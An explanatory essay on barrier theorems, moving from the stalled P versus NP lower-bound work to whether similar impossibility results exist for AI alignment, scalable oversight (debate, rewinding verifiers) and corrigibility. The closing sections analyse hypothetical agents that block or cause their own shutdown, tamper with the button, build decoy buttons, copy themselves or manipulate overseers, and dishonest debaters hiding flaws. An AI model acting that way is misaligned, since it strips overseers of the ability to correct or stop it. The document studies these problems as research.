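The run of major results ended in 1987, seven years before Razborov and Rudich presented natural proofs. Researchers still proved some lower bounds after that. In 1990 Ran Raz and Avi Wigderson proved that circuits without NOT gates need linear depth for perfect matching, and in 1993 Håstad raised the record lower bound for formula size to almost n³. But nobody could extend the bounds for constant-depth circuits to circuits with majority gates or gates that count modulo 6, and the record for general circuits stayed at about 3n.

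Razborov and Rudich's paper did not cause the slowdown. The obstacle it describes could have, because that obstacle existed before the paper did, but it explains well only the failure to prove lower bounds for circuits with majority gates. There is much weaker evidence that circuits with gates that count modulo 6 can compute pseudorandom functions, and the barrier does not rule out a natural proof of an n² lower bound for general circuits.

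After 1994 the theorem probably did slow progress in another way, by discouraging researchers. Arora admitted that he and others hardly worked on circuit lower bounds afterwards, which is direct evidence of this. Other researchers ignored the theorem. One commenter on *Who's Afraid of Natural Proofs?*, who had worked on lower bounds for years, called both largeness and constructivity artificial and urged readers not to look at any barriers.

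### Work outside the blocked families

Few attempts on P versus NP avoid all three barriers. In the 1990s, arguments that combined arithmetization with diagonalization seemed to avoid them, but the algebrization theorem of 2008 showed that these arguments could not settle the question either. The main remaining approaches are Mulmuley and Sohoni's geometric complexity theory and Williams's method of turning fast algorithms into lower bounds.

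*A Panel on P vs NP* (2017) describes a principle behind both, which Aaronson calls "ironic complexity" and Mulmuley calls the "flip". Proving that one problem is harder than anyone knows may first require proving that another is easier than anyone knows. Few people expect the geometric approach to settle the question. Gasarch reports in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* that 11 respondents named it in 2012, and that 8 of the 93 who predicted a technique in the 2019 poll alluded to it.

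Work outside the barriers did better, measured by the theorems it produced. Williams's bound for ACC avoids all three barriers, and the VP ≠ VNP proofs of November 2026 may well avoid their algebraic counterparts. But none of this work has settled P versus NP, and some of it has made little progress. The detailed case analysis behind the bounds for general circuits also falls outside the natural proofs barrier, yet it has barely improved the best known bound since 1984. Failed attempts are also less well documented than successes, so the outside techniques may look better than they are.

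### Did theorists draw the families around the failures?

A sceptic can object that the barriers fit past attempts only because theorists defined them afterwards. One could put every failed proof of P ≠ NP into a single family without explaining why any of them failed. If a definition is made to fit old proofs, its fit is no evidence that it explains their failure. The test is whether it also excludes arguments that nobody had tried yet.

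A less famous barrier passes this test, although it began as a response to one failed proof. In a 1987 preprint, Swart claimed to prove P = NP by writing the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest tour of n cities) as a linear program with about n⁸ variables and constraints. Polynomial-time algorithms can solve linear programs, which optimize a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. Mihalis Yannakakis responded by proving that no polynomial-size linear program of the symmetric kind Swart used can describe the set of tours. In 2012 Fiorini and colleagues extended the result to all polynomial-size linear programs, symmetric or not, including those nobody had written down.

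In 2014 Rothvoß proved that perfect matching also needs exponentially large linear programs, even though matching is in P. So the failure of this route to P = NP is not evidence for or against P = NP.

Relativization passes the test too. For 14 years after 1975, nobody solved a problem that had conflicting oracles, and those who finally did had to use a new technique. Algebrization is more open to the objection. Aaronson and Wigderson fitted their definition to existing arithmetization proofs, and others have since proposed replacements for it. Natural proofs fall somewhere in between. The definition describes the successful proofs of the 1980s, but the theorem also covers natural properties nobody has thought of yet.

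### Missing tools

John Conway gave a simpler explanation in the 2002 poll. He thought P versus NP "shouldn't really be a hard problem", but that mathematicians had come to the subject late and had not yet developed any techniques for proving computations hard. In the same poll, Richard Karp expected that traditional proof techniques would not be enough and that the solution would need something entirely new.

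Aaronson likewise sees no "great mystery" in the lack of a proof. People asked for proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and of the impossibility of squaring the circle centuries before the necessary mathematics existed. He accepts that any proof of P ≠ NP must overcome the three barriers, but he thinks the central difficulty is that clever algorithms are so varied. Satisfiability is NP-complete with three terms per clause but takes linear time with two. Colouring a graph so that neighbours differ is NP-complete with three colours but easy with two. Almost any reason one can think of for the hard version to be hard would also apply to the easy version. In the 2012 poll he called this obstacle, which has no theorem, the biggest barrier of all.

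A proof must also avoid overstating how hard 3-SAT is. A randomized algorithm from 1999 solves it in about (4/3)^n steps. For 100 variables, that is roughly 3 trillion steps, while there are more than 10^30 possible assignments, so no correct proof can imply that one must try every assignment. If the 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 are correct, no correct proof can imply any lower bound of the form c^n with c above 1.

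Fortnow's view has hardly changed in 24 years. In 2002 he said that complexity theorists had no techniques that came close to settling P versus NP, and that a solution might take 5 years or 500. In June 2026 he wrote on the blog Computational Complexity that he still saw no viable approach. He suggested starting with something far simpler, such as showing that satisfiability has no quadratic-time algorithm, but added that nobody would succeed at that either.

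These accounts are compatible with the barriers. Each barrier theorem describes something a new tool must do, such as use a property of computation that would no longer hold if an oracle were added. But a tool can meet all these requirements and still fail, and the lack of even modest lower bounds suggests that the three theorems identify only some of what is missing.

### Too few people?

In 2002 Béla Bollobás recalled that he and Charles Read had worked on P versus NP in the 1980s and held a celebratory dinner before they found a fatal mistake. He had not returned to the problem, because the danger of wasting a year was "rather off-putting". Ron Fagin spent a few days a year on it. By then he had thought at least twice that he had proved that NP differs from coNP (the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates), which would imply P ≠ NP, and at least twice that he had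 proved NP and coNP equal. None of these proofs survived longer than about three days.

Hal Gabow took the opposite view in the 2019 poll, predicting a solution by 2029 because too many smart people were working on the problem for it to stay open. Nobody has measured how much time people spend on it. If they spend little, the barriers may be part of the reason, as they were for Arora.

### What if P = NP?

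If P = NP, no proof of P ≠ NP exists, and the failure to find one needs no further explanation. The Navier–Stokes results show that people can spend decades trying to prove something false. The natural proofs barrier would also not hold, because it depends on one-way functions, which cannot exist if P = NP. Anyone who uses that barrier to explain the stall is therefore assuming that P ≠ NP.

Gasarch's polls show how unpopular this possibility is:

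| | 2002 | 2012 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 100 | 152 | 124 |
| P ≠ NP | 61 | 126 | 109 |
| P = NP | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| Independent of the usual axioms | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Expected an answer before 2100 | 62 | 81 | 84 |

The share of respondents who chose P ≠ NP rose from 61% in 2002 to 83% in the next poll and 88% in 2019. Part of the rise may be due to the polls' format, since 22 people gave no opinion in 2002, while the 2019 poll was an online survey with fixed answers. Among the respondents Gasarch classed as experts in 2019, 99% chose P ≠ NP. None of the polls included a question about whether the barriers explain the lack of progress.

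The experts could be wrong. Lane Hemaspaandra, who edited the column that published the polls, points out that most theorists once thought IP could not possibly contain PSPACE, but it does. They also wrongly believed that nondeterministic machines with logarithmic memory could not solve the complements of the problems they can solve.

The best argument against P = NP is that it would leave the failure to find a fast algorithm for NP-complete problems unexplained. As Aaronson says, lower bounds are hard to prove, so decades without one are no surprise. But if P = NP, the software industry has spent half a century without finding even a promising lead towards a fast algorithm that exists. Researchers have also classified thousands of problems as NP-complete and thousands more as being in P, and a single problem in both groups would have proved P = NP. Sometimes only a small change in a problem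 separates the two groups. If every clause of a 3-SAT formula has exactly three terms, a fast algorithm can satisfy at least 7/8 of the clauses. Håstad proved in 1997 that a fast algorithm guaranteed to satisfy any fixed fraction above 7/8, even just for satisfiable formulas, would imply P = NP.

### Unprovability

P versus NP might be independent of the standard axioms of set theory, but Aaronson calls this a "free-floating speculation". All the independence results he knows of concern formal systems themselves, infinite sets, weak systems or unusual combinatorial statements, and P versus NP wouldn't fit any of these groups. Shai Ben-David and Shai Halevi found that the usual ways of proving a statement independent of Peano arithmetic also show that it can't be proved even after adding every true statement of the form "all numbers have this checkable property" as an axiom. If P ≠ NP were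 independent in this strong sense, NP-complete problems would have algorithms taking n^(α(n)) steps at infinitely many input lengths. The exponent α(n) grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any input that could exist, so P would almost equal NP.

Unprovability in weaker theories is a more serious possibility. Bounded arithmetic is a group of fragments of Peano arithmetic that restrict the functions a proof can define, for example to those computable in polynomial time. In 1995 Razborov used the natural proofs idea to show that, under a cryptographic assumption, some of these fragments cannot prove that satisfiability needs superpolynomial circuits.

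Such a result improves on the natural proofs barrier by also covering indirect arguments, since no chain of steps inside a theory can reach a bound that the theory cannot prove. Garlík and colleagues discuss a much stronger claim, the Krajíček–Razborov conjecture, which states that Extended Frege has no polynomial-size proof of a superpolynomial Boolean circuit lower bound for any function. Extended Frege is a propositional proof system in which each line is in effect a Boolean circuit. Moritz Müller and Ján Pich, among others, have shown that it can prove known lower bounds for restricted circuits. If the conjecture is true, polynomial-size Extended Frege proofs cannot extend these results to superpolynomial bounds for general circuits.

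That would be a barrier with a sharper boundary, so it would support the explanation from blocked techniques more than compete with it. Unprovability in a weak system does not by itself stop mathematicians. For example, in a paper from October 2026, Garlík and colleagues prove that Polynomial Calculus Resolution, a system whose lines are sums of monomials, has no short proof of any superpolynomial algebraic circuit lower bound when the arithmetic is modulo 2. A month later, Anthropic released its proof of such a bound over every field, including the integers modulo 2.

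### What barren years show

Two forecasts of when P versus NP will be solved give every year of failure equal weight, but a year spent on techniques that cannot work is no evidence about other techniques. Beame reasoned in 2011 that the problem was 40 years old, so he would bet even money on a solution in the next 40. *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* (2019) quotes *New Scientist*'s 2010 estimate, based on a small set of solved conjectures, of a roughly 50% chance of a solution by 2024.

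Suppose a solution is either "within reach", with a 30% chance of success per decade, or "far off", with a 2% chance, and we start by giving the two equal odds. If people spend five decades on techniques that no barrier blocks, the chance that all five fail is 0.7⁵ = 0.168 if a solution is within reach and 0.98⁵ = 0.904 if it is far off. After five failures, the probability of "within reach" is

0.168 / (0.168 + 0.904) ≈ 16%.

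If researchers spend all five decades on blocked techniques, failure is certain in both cases and the probability stays at 50%. If they spend one of those decades on other techniques, the probability is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.98), or about 42%.

| Decades on unblocked techniques | Probability of "within reach" | Chance of success in the next decade |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 16% | 6% |
| 1 of 5 | 42% | 14% |
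| 0 of 5 | 50% | 16% |

(The last column assumes that people spend the next decade on unblocked techniques.)

So barrier theorems, which most people take as bad news, can make past failure less discouraging. The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **The chance of success per decade stays constant.** Fortnow made the same assumption, half seriously, in the 2019 poll when he called the date "a Poisson distribution" and said he would always answer 50 years. More researchers or better tools would raise the chance, and AI systems may already have done so.
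- **There are only two possibilities.** Aaronson said in 2012 that he couldn't tell whether a proof would take decades, centuries or millennia.
- **Blocked work has no chance of success and teaches nothing about other routes.** In fact, arithmetization and the circuit bounds of the 1980s both supplied parts of later proofs.
- **One can tell how the decades were spent.** If half the effort in all five decades went into unblocked techniques, that amounts to two and a half decades of trying, and the probability of "within reach" falls to 30%. If a tenth did, it is 46%.
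- **Finding a barrier is not itself evidence that the problem is hard.**

The last assumption is the most doubtful, because barriers of this kind may be more common around problems that really are far off. If they are twice as likely there, the 50% in the table drops to 33% and the 42% to 26%, though nobody knows the true ratio. Under the assumption, a new barrier theorem only moves some past failures from the unblocked column to the blocked one, as the 2008 theorem did with the arithmetization work of the 1990s, so a field could become steadily more hopeful by proving that nothing it had tried could work.

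## What would a barrier theorem for an alignment problem have to show?

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what people intend, even when the systems are more capable than the people supervising them. Much of the work is experimental, but some researchers have tried to prove which methods can and cannot succeed.

A barrier theorem for alignment, like one for P versus NP, would need a precise goal, a defined family of techniques that includes real proposals, and a proof that no technique in the family can achieve the goal.

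The target is the hardest part to specify. P ≠ NP is an exact statement, and mathematicians agree on what would count as a proof of it, but nobody has a comparable statement of what it means for an AI system to be aligned. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists the definition of honesty as an open problem and offers only an "initial guess". *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) bases its safety argument partly on the assumption that human judges reward correct answers reliably enough, which is a claim about people that no theorem can prove.

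One can partly avoid this difficulty, because a barrier theorem only needs a precise condition that every solution would have to meet. If no technique in the family can meet that condition, none can solve the problem, however people end up defining it. (The shutdown theorems about corrigible agents take this approach.)

Complexity theorists working on P versus NP want a proof, so a barrier to proofs is a barrier to their goal. Alignment is different because an AI system could be safe even if nobody could prove it. Most of the general results so far are about proving safety, not achieving it.

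### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Rice proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Suppose that a program D could tell which programs are aligned. Say that a program that never answers is not aligned, and let G be a program that is. Given any program M and input w, write a new program that first runs M on w, discards the result and then behaves like G. If M halts on w, the new program is aligned. If M doesn't halt, the new program never answers, so it isn't aligned. D would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be impossible. (If a silent program does count as aligned, the same argument works with a misaligned G.)

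Rice's theorem is an impossibility result about judging every program, and it doesn't identify any family of alignment techniques that fails. Developers don't have to judge every program, because they can design a system to be checkable and refuse to use one they can't check. The theorem also implies that no program can decide, for every program, whether it sorts lists correctly, yet programmers have proved many sorting programs correct. Arguing from Rice's theorem that safe AI is impossible therefore has the same flaw as Deolalikar's attempt on P versus NP, because the same reasoning would rule out something people can do.

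### The verification trilemma

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) combines Rice's theorem with results about neural networks. A verifier receives an AI system and outputs "aligned" or "unaligned". It is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system, complete if it never rejects an aligned one, and tractable if it runs in polynomial time. Agarwal gives two theorems to support the claim that no verifier can have all three properties when alignment depends on a system's behaviour on every possible input.

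The first theorem states that a sound and complete verifier cannot be tractable. For systems that can simulate any program, the proof uses Rice's theorem. Agarwal accepts that this part doesn't apply to language models in use, because they have fixed context windows and finite precision. For ordinary feedforward networks, the proof assumes P ≠ NP and relies on a 2017 result by Katz and colleagues that checking linear conditions on a network's outputs is NP-complete. This argument supports a narrower theorem than Agarwal's, which covers "any non-trivial alignment property". For example, having a positive output when the input is 0 is a non-trivial property, but a verifier can check it by running the network once.

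The second theorem is that a sound and tractable verifier cannot be complete, because it has time to query a system on only finitely many inputs. Agarwal's example is a classifier that takes a number x between 0 and 1, outputs 1 when x is greater than θ, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. The classifiers with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06, so a verifier that queries no input in that range can't tell the aligned one from the other.

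This proof fails because, by Agarwal's own definition, the verifier receives the system itself, so it can read θ and compare it with 0.05. Even a verifier limited to queries could distinguish the two classifiers by asking about x = 0.05, where the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. Agarwal also derives a minimum error rate for this example, but only by choosing the standard of alignment after the verifier has chosen its queries, so the verifier can't choose queries that test for that standard. The general proof assumes only that two systems can agree on every query and still have different alignment scores, but it needs one score to pass and the other to fail. Scores of 0.97 and 0.96, for example, are different, but both pass a threshold of 0.95.

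Both theorems also rule out a verifier that is sound, complete and tractable at once, so either alone would establish the trilemma. Agarwal argues that the second would hold even if P = NP. But in that case a program could read a network's weights and check linear conditions on it in polynomial time. That leaves the first theorem, for properties that really are hard to check.

An experiment in the paper shows that a verification method can fail even when verification is possible. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 throughout a square region. Interval bound propagation, a fast method that tracks the range of values each unit can take, certified up to 49% of the region but failed at 64% and above. But 32 units divide the plane into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear on each, so a program can find the network's exact minimum by checking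 the corners of the pieces.

The natural reply to the theorem is to give up any one of the three properties, for instance by certifying only a bounded region of inputs. Agarwal accepts that this makes verification possible.

### Worst cases and tolerances

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes broader claims, including that safe systems occupy zero volume in the space of possible systems and that checking safety is coNP-complete. The second claim is plausible for worst-case safety. Given any Boolean formula, one can build a system that does something catastrophic exactly when its input satisfies the formula. That system is safe if and only if the formula is unsatisfiable, so checking safety is at least as hard as checking unsatisfiability.

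The hardness depends on Yao's assumption that a system is safe only if no input leads to catastrophe. If the formula has 100 variables and one satisfying assignment, the system fails on only one of more than 10^30 inputs. Yao says the result also holds with a nonzero tolerance ε, but defines "ε-robust" safety as safe behaviour on every input and on everything within distance ε of it. This definition allows no catastrophes, whatever the value of ε, because it already covers every input.

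Tolerating failures on a small share of inputs makes the problem much easier. Yao argues for a limit of one failure per billion inputs. If a system exceeds that limit, about 4.6 billion random tests will reveal a failure with 99% probability. The number of tests needed grows with 1/ε, where ε is the highest failure rate allowed, rather than exponentially with the length of the input. This approach assumes that the tests resemble real use and that someone can recognise harm, and it gives little protection against an attacker who already knows a bad input.

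Another of Yao's theorems states that the acceptable error must fall to zero as AI systems become more capable. The proof assumes that a higher error rate never makes a catastrophe less likely. That assumption allows for a system that makes only minor errors when its error rate is below 1%, and for such a system a 1% error rate could remain acceptable. Points in a set of zero volume can also be easy to find, just as it is easy to find a point on a line even though the line has zero area in a plane. In June 2025, Yao described a Lean check of the core theorems as "in progress".

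*On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) reports that a simplified form of "semantic self-verification" is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether ambiguous terms can be interpreted consistently under given constraints. Young's reduction from 3-SAT turns each variable into a term with two meanings and each clause into a constraint. The paper does not include the full proof, but the result is believable because the problem is so close to satisfiability.

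NP-completeness implies less about AI systems than Young suggests. It means that some sets of constraints are hard, and the ones people write might not be among them. If each constraint involves only two terms, for example, the problem becomes 2-SAT, which takes linear time. A system that finds a consistent interpretation can also present it as a certificate that others can check quickly. Young asks whether restricting a system's states or actions would make the problem tractable, which seems a better question than whether the unrestricted version is hard.

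*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* is closer in form to a barrier theorem because it uses cryptographic assumptions to rule out a class of safety filters external to the language model.

### Human judgement as an oracle

The closest match to relativization comes from scalable oversight, the problem of how people or weak AI systems can check the work of stronger ones. IP = PSPACE lets a weak verifier check the claims of a powerful, untrusted prover, but it requires a detailed mathematical description of what is being checked, and many tasks depend on human judgement. A lawyer can say whether a contract clause is acceptable, but nobody can write that judgement as a Boolean formula, so a proof has to treat the lawyer as an oracle.

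The sum-check protocol then fails at the same step as with any other oracle. To finish, the verifier needs the value of a polynomial at a point such as (5, 3). A person can't supply that value, because questions are encoded in 0s and 1s and (5, 3) doesn't encode one. The proof by Chang and colleagues that a random oracle separates IP from PSPACE therefore describes a practical problem for AI oversight. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) quotes UK AISI's conclusion that an interactive proof result must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. This is a rule of thumb, and it wouldn't apply where a known program can replace the human judge.

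In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. For a formula with alternating quantifiers, one debater chooses values for the "there is" variables and the other chooses values for the "for every" variables. Once every variable has a value, the judge evaluates the formula, asking the oracle only ordinary questions. Debate can therefore solve every problem in PSPACE, with any oracle, but the honest debater may need exponential time to find the right moves.

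*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed that requirement for polynomial-time computations. Suppose debater A has carried out a computation of about a million steps, some of which depend on human judgement. A states what the computer's memory contained halfway through, and B picks the half it claims contains a mistake. After 20 rounds of this, one step remains, and the judge checks it. In a stronger version, A writes out the whole computation, B points to a mistake, and the judge checks only that place. In both versions, the number of questions people must answer stays constant however long the computation is.

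People don't always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow an oracle that says yes with some probability. Their example is a review of studies on caffeine and learning. A predicts that three quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in one study, and B disputes this. The judge asks raters, and A wins if the share who find the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

Small errors in many such predictions could add up to a wrong answer. The theorem therefore assumes a limit K on the computation's sensitivity, meaning that if no probability changes by more than 0.01, the probability of the final answer changes by less than 0.01K. The judge then needs on the order of K² human answers. With K = 1, the protocol as published takes 192 × 150² × ln 100, or about 20 million, human answers to settle one disputed step. (The Lean version of the proof uses different constants.) The theorem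 shows that the number of human answers need not grow with the length of the computation, but it doesn't show that collecting that many is practical.

The guarantee also covers only arguments that a person could check step by step, given enough time. For harder problems, a dishonest debater might produce an argument whose flaw its opponent can't find. In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate to deal with such "obfuscated arguments", but it assumes stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't change the answer much. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* says that the protocol gives no answer where stability fails, which makes it less useful but not unsafe.

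In a forum comment, Irving adds that the first debater must know how to answer the claims in the argument correctly. Without this condition, one could still use arithmetization, extending the problem to polynomials over a finite field, to generate as much "independent evidence" as one liked, and stability would be too easy to satisfy.

None of these protocols corrects mistakes that people share. An oracle is right by definition, but if most raters have the same bias, a debate can reproduce it. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* notes that both UK AISI and Anthropic regard this as a weakness of debate.

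### Oversight with a single prover

Debate assumes that the two AI systems have similar abilities and that one of them argues for the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi doubt that either assumption is realistic and ask whether a verifier could work with only one untrusted prover.

*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proved that no succinct argument can verify every computation that queries a random oracle. A succinct argument is a short proof that only has to resist cheaters with limited computing power, and the result holds even if the verifier can question the prover. To illustrate the difficulty, suppose a computation asks a million yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of yeses is odd. One false answer changes the result, and a verifier that checks 1,000 answers at random has only a 0.1% chance of finding it.

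This result has all three parts of a barrier theorem. The target is to verify any computation that uses an oracle while doing much less work than repeating it would take. The family consists of single-prover methods that work with every oracle, and the theorem shows that none of them reaches the target. A method that used known facts about how people make judgements would fall outside the family. The target is much narrower than alignment, though, because a system can compute an answer correctly and still act against people's interests.

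Researchers have found ways past this barrier by restricting the computation or the oracle. Chen and colleagues consider computations that are ε-robust, meaning that the output stays the same if a share ε of the oracle's answers change. If a prover claims a false output for such a computation, more than a share ε of its reported answers must be false. With ε = 1%, checking 459 random answers finds at least one false answer with 99% probability. The verifier must also confirm that the prover asked the right questions, which takes most of the technical work. Chen and colleagues also handle oracles that are low-degree polynomials, where the verifier needs only one query. The algebrization barrier allows the same kind of help, which is available when the oracle is a stored database that can be extended to such a polynomial, but not when it is a person.

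*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the verifier's work for robust computations by using the verifier's control of the machine that runs the AI model. The verifier saves the model's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks another. The model can't adapt its answers to earlier questions because it has no memory of them, provided that it can't store information elsewhere. In tests with an image classifier as the oracle, the verifier made a median of about 76 queries, while direct evaluation took up to 67 million. The method saved running time only on computations with more than about seven million queries.

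The chance of accepting a false result in these tests was at most 2^(−40). Random checks can achieve that with 76 queries only if the computation tolerates false answers to about 30% of its questions. Many important tasks can't tolerate any false answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that misplaced commas in laws and contracts have cost governments and companies millions of dollars. If a contract is acceptable only when every clause is, one false answer can change the verdict. Debate can handle this case if the opponent can be trusted to point out the bad clause.

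### Is it too early to look for barriers?

The best argument for looking for barrier theorems in alignment is that the relativization barrier has already helped. It gave researchers a reason not to rely on IP = PSPACE for tasks that depend on human judgement, and they developed robust computations and rewinding while trying to get past it. UK AISI asks for impossibility results as well as guarantees. One of its open problems is to prove that the estimator in prover-estimator debate needs exponential time, or to find a faster one. Another is to find tasks that people would want AI systems to do but for which an untrusted prover and a weaker verifier provably can't guarantee safety.

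The history of P versus NP suggests reasons to wait before attempting a barrier theorem for alignment. Complexity theorists defined natural proofs and algebrization after studying many successful proofs, and alignment has few successes to study. A definition that fits only today's proposals might not rule out anything researchers try next. Arora's regret about giving up circuit lower bounds shows that a barrier can also discourage people from looking for approaches it doesn't rule out.

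Existing theory may also be poorly suited to stating such theorems. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* sorts proposals by the hardest problems they could solve if training found the best possible model. Debate, for instance, reaches PSPACE. These results are lower bounds on what each method can do, whereas a barrier would require upper bounds. The analysis also models a person as a machine that can solve any problem in P, but complexity classes describe how the time or memory needed grows with problem size, and human judges have fixed limits. One commenter objected that people can solve small satisfiability problems but can't multiply a trillion numbers, although multiplication is in P.

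These objections are strongest against a barrier theorem for alignment as a whole, where a proof would mostly test somebody's definition of alignment. They are weaker for oversight protocols, which have precise targets and existing theorems to learn from. A negative result about oversight protocols can be useful even if its target is too ambitious. For example, the proof about random oracles relies on computations in which every answer matters, and Chen, Kalai and Xi made verification possible by removing that feature.

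## Are there barrier theorems for corrigibility?

Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating its overseers. Most theorems about it deal with a small part of the problem, which is how to design an agent that leaves its own off switch alone. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called this the shutdown problem. They looked for a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome, under which an agent would meet five requirements:

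1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It doesn't try to prevent a press.
3. It doesn't try to cause a press.
4. It builds successors and helpers only if they obey the button too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its task as well as it can.

They found no utility function that met all five.

### Paying an agent to accept shutdown

Suppose that finishing a task is worth 10 to an agent, shutdown is worth 0, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press its shutdown button. If the agent leaves the button alone, it expects 5. If it can block the button and lose only 1 by doing so, it gets 9, so it does. If shutdown were worth 20, a certain press would give the agent 20 instead of an expected 15, so it would try to cause one. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might then deliberately do harm so that people would press it.

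Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, had proposed a remedy called utility indifference. If someone presses the button, the agent receives a compensating payment:

payment = (expected task value without a press) − (expected shutdown value after a press).

Here the compensation is 10 − 0 = 10. The agent gets 10 whether or not anyone presses the button, but only 9 if it gives up 1 to block the press. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent won't give up any task value to change the probability of a press.

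Unfortunately, the agent won't give up any utility to keep the button working either. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machines stop after a press would lower its utility by 0.01. The designers set the loss at 1,000 if the machines keep running after a press.

| | Value without a press | Shutdown value after a press | Payment | Total after a press |
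|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines obey the button | 9.99 | 0 | 9.99 | 9.99 |
| Machines ignore the button | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The agent chooses the machines that ignore the button. A larger penalty wouldn't help, because the payment would grow with it.

Utility indifference also rewards an agent for avoiding bad news. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent 10 for heads and 0 for tails, for an expected value of 5. Now suppose the agent builds a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, when the agent gets 10, so utility indifference gives it 10 on tails as well. The arm therefore raises the agent's expected value from 5 to 10. Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this problem, but they considered the machinery problem harder.

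The machinery example also shows a conflict between requirements 4 and 5. If requirement 5 means that the agent must act exactly like a pure task maximizer until someone presses the button, it can't give up even 0.01 to meet requirement 4, so no agent can meet both. But this impossibility depends on a very strict reading of "otherwise". Designers could allow a small loss on the task, though Soares and colleagues point out that someone would have to decide how much. They suspected that no simple combination of a task utility and a shutdown utility would work, but proved only that particular combinations fail.

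### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, covers a much larger family of agents, including some that no utility function can describe. In the basic setting, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. These actions change only the probability of a press, say to 50%, 10% and 90%. Thornley's three theorems use the following conditions:

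| Condition | What it requires of the agent | Theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available. | 1, 2, 3 |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. | 1, 2, 3 |
| Backward Induction | It predicts what it would do at the next step and takes this into account. | 1 |
| Better Chances | It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y. | 1 |
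| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between two equally good outcomes makes no difference to it. | 1 |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | It doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the button. | 1 |
| Completeness | Given any two options, it prefers one or finds them exactly equal. | 2, 3 |
| Pareto Indifference | Only its success at each step and the time of any shutdown matter to it. | 3 |
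| Patience | It will give up something now for enough of a gain later. | 3 |

By the First Theorem, an agent that meets the first six conditions will try to prevent a press if it prefers to keep running, and to cause one if it prefers to shut down. Under the two indifference conditions, the outcome after a press is equally good whichever action led to it, and so is the outcome without a press, so the actions differ only in how likely they make a press. By Better Chances, an agent that prefers to keep running would rather have a 90% chance of doing so than a 50% chance.

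This theorem does not apply to an agent with no preference between running and shutting down, but the Second Theorem shows that such indifference is rare if the agent's preferences are complete. Suppose an agent looks for facts and, between runs of the same length, always prefers the one that finds more. If it is indifferent between finding 3 facts in a short run and 3 in a long one, it must prefer 4 facts in a long run to 3 in a short one. If either run can yield 0 to 5 facts, there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. The agent can be indifferent in at most 6 of them, and in the others it has a reason to influence the button.

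The Third Theorem suggests that an agent can find tampering worthwhile even when it has to give up a lot to do it. Suppose that the agent would give up 50 facts today to find 101 tomorrow, and that it doesn't care about running for an extra day on which it finds nothing. Then it would also give up 50 facts today to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding the 101. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up to prevent shutdown, but an agent needs patience to be of much use.

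Together, the theorems have the form of a barrier. The goal is a competent agent that doesn't try to influence its button, the family consists of agents that meet the conditions, and the theorems show that members of the family will often fail. Any agent that reliably succeeds must violate at least one condition, so the theorems also identify the possible ways around the barrier. The result is weaker than relativization, which excludes every proof in its family. Thornley's theorems show that these agents have reason to tamper with the button in many situations, but a given agent might never encounter one.

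Most of the conditions are hard to drop. An agent that violates Backward Induction doesn't think even one step ahead, and Better Chances is close to a minimum for sensible action under uncertainty. Utility indifference violates Option Set Independence, with the results described above. Developers could train an agent to dislike tampering, but it could still mislead people, build a decoy button or make copies of itself that ignore the real one. Thornley argues that nobody can yet tell whether a trained aversion covers all such methods or would withstand a large enough temptation. In 2024 Thornley suggested trying to drop the remaining condition, completeness, but did not claim that this would work.

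*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) instead drops the requirement that an agent not try to get its shutdown button pressed. It proposes agents whose only final goal is to be shut down, and argues that this approach can overcome the danger that such an agent would manipulate people into pressing the button.

### Agents with incomplete preferences

Someone might have no preference between a job in Oslo and a job in Lima, and still have none after the Oslo employer adds $100 to the salary. If they had valued the two jobs exactly equally, the extra $100 would have made them prefer Oslo. This insensitivity to small improvements is possible when preferences are incomplete.

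*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length (POST, for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories"). Together with other conditions, POST implies Neutrality+, which means roughly that, when choosing, the agent ignores how its actions change the odds of each run length.

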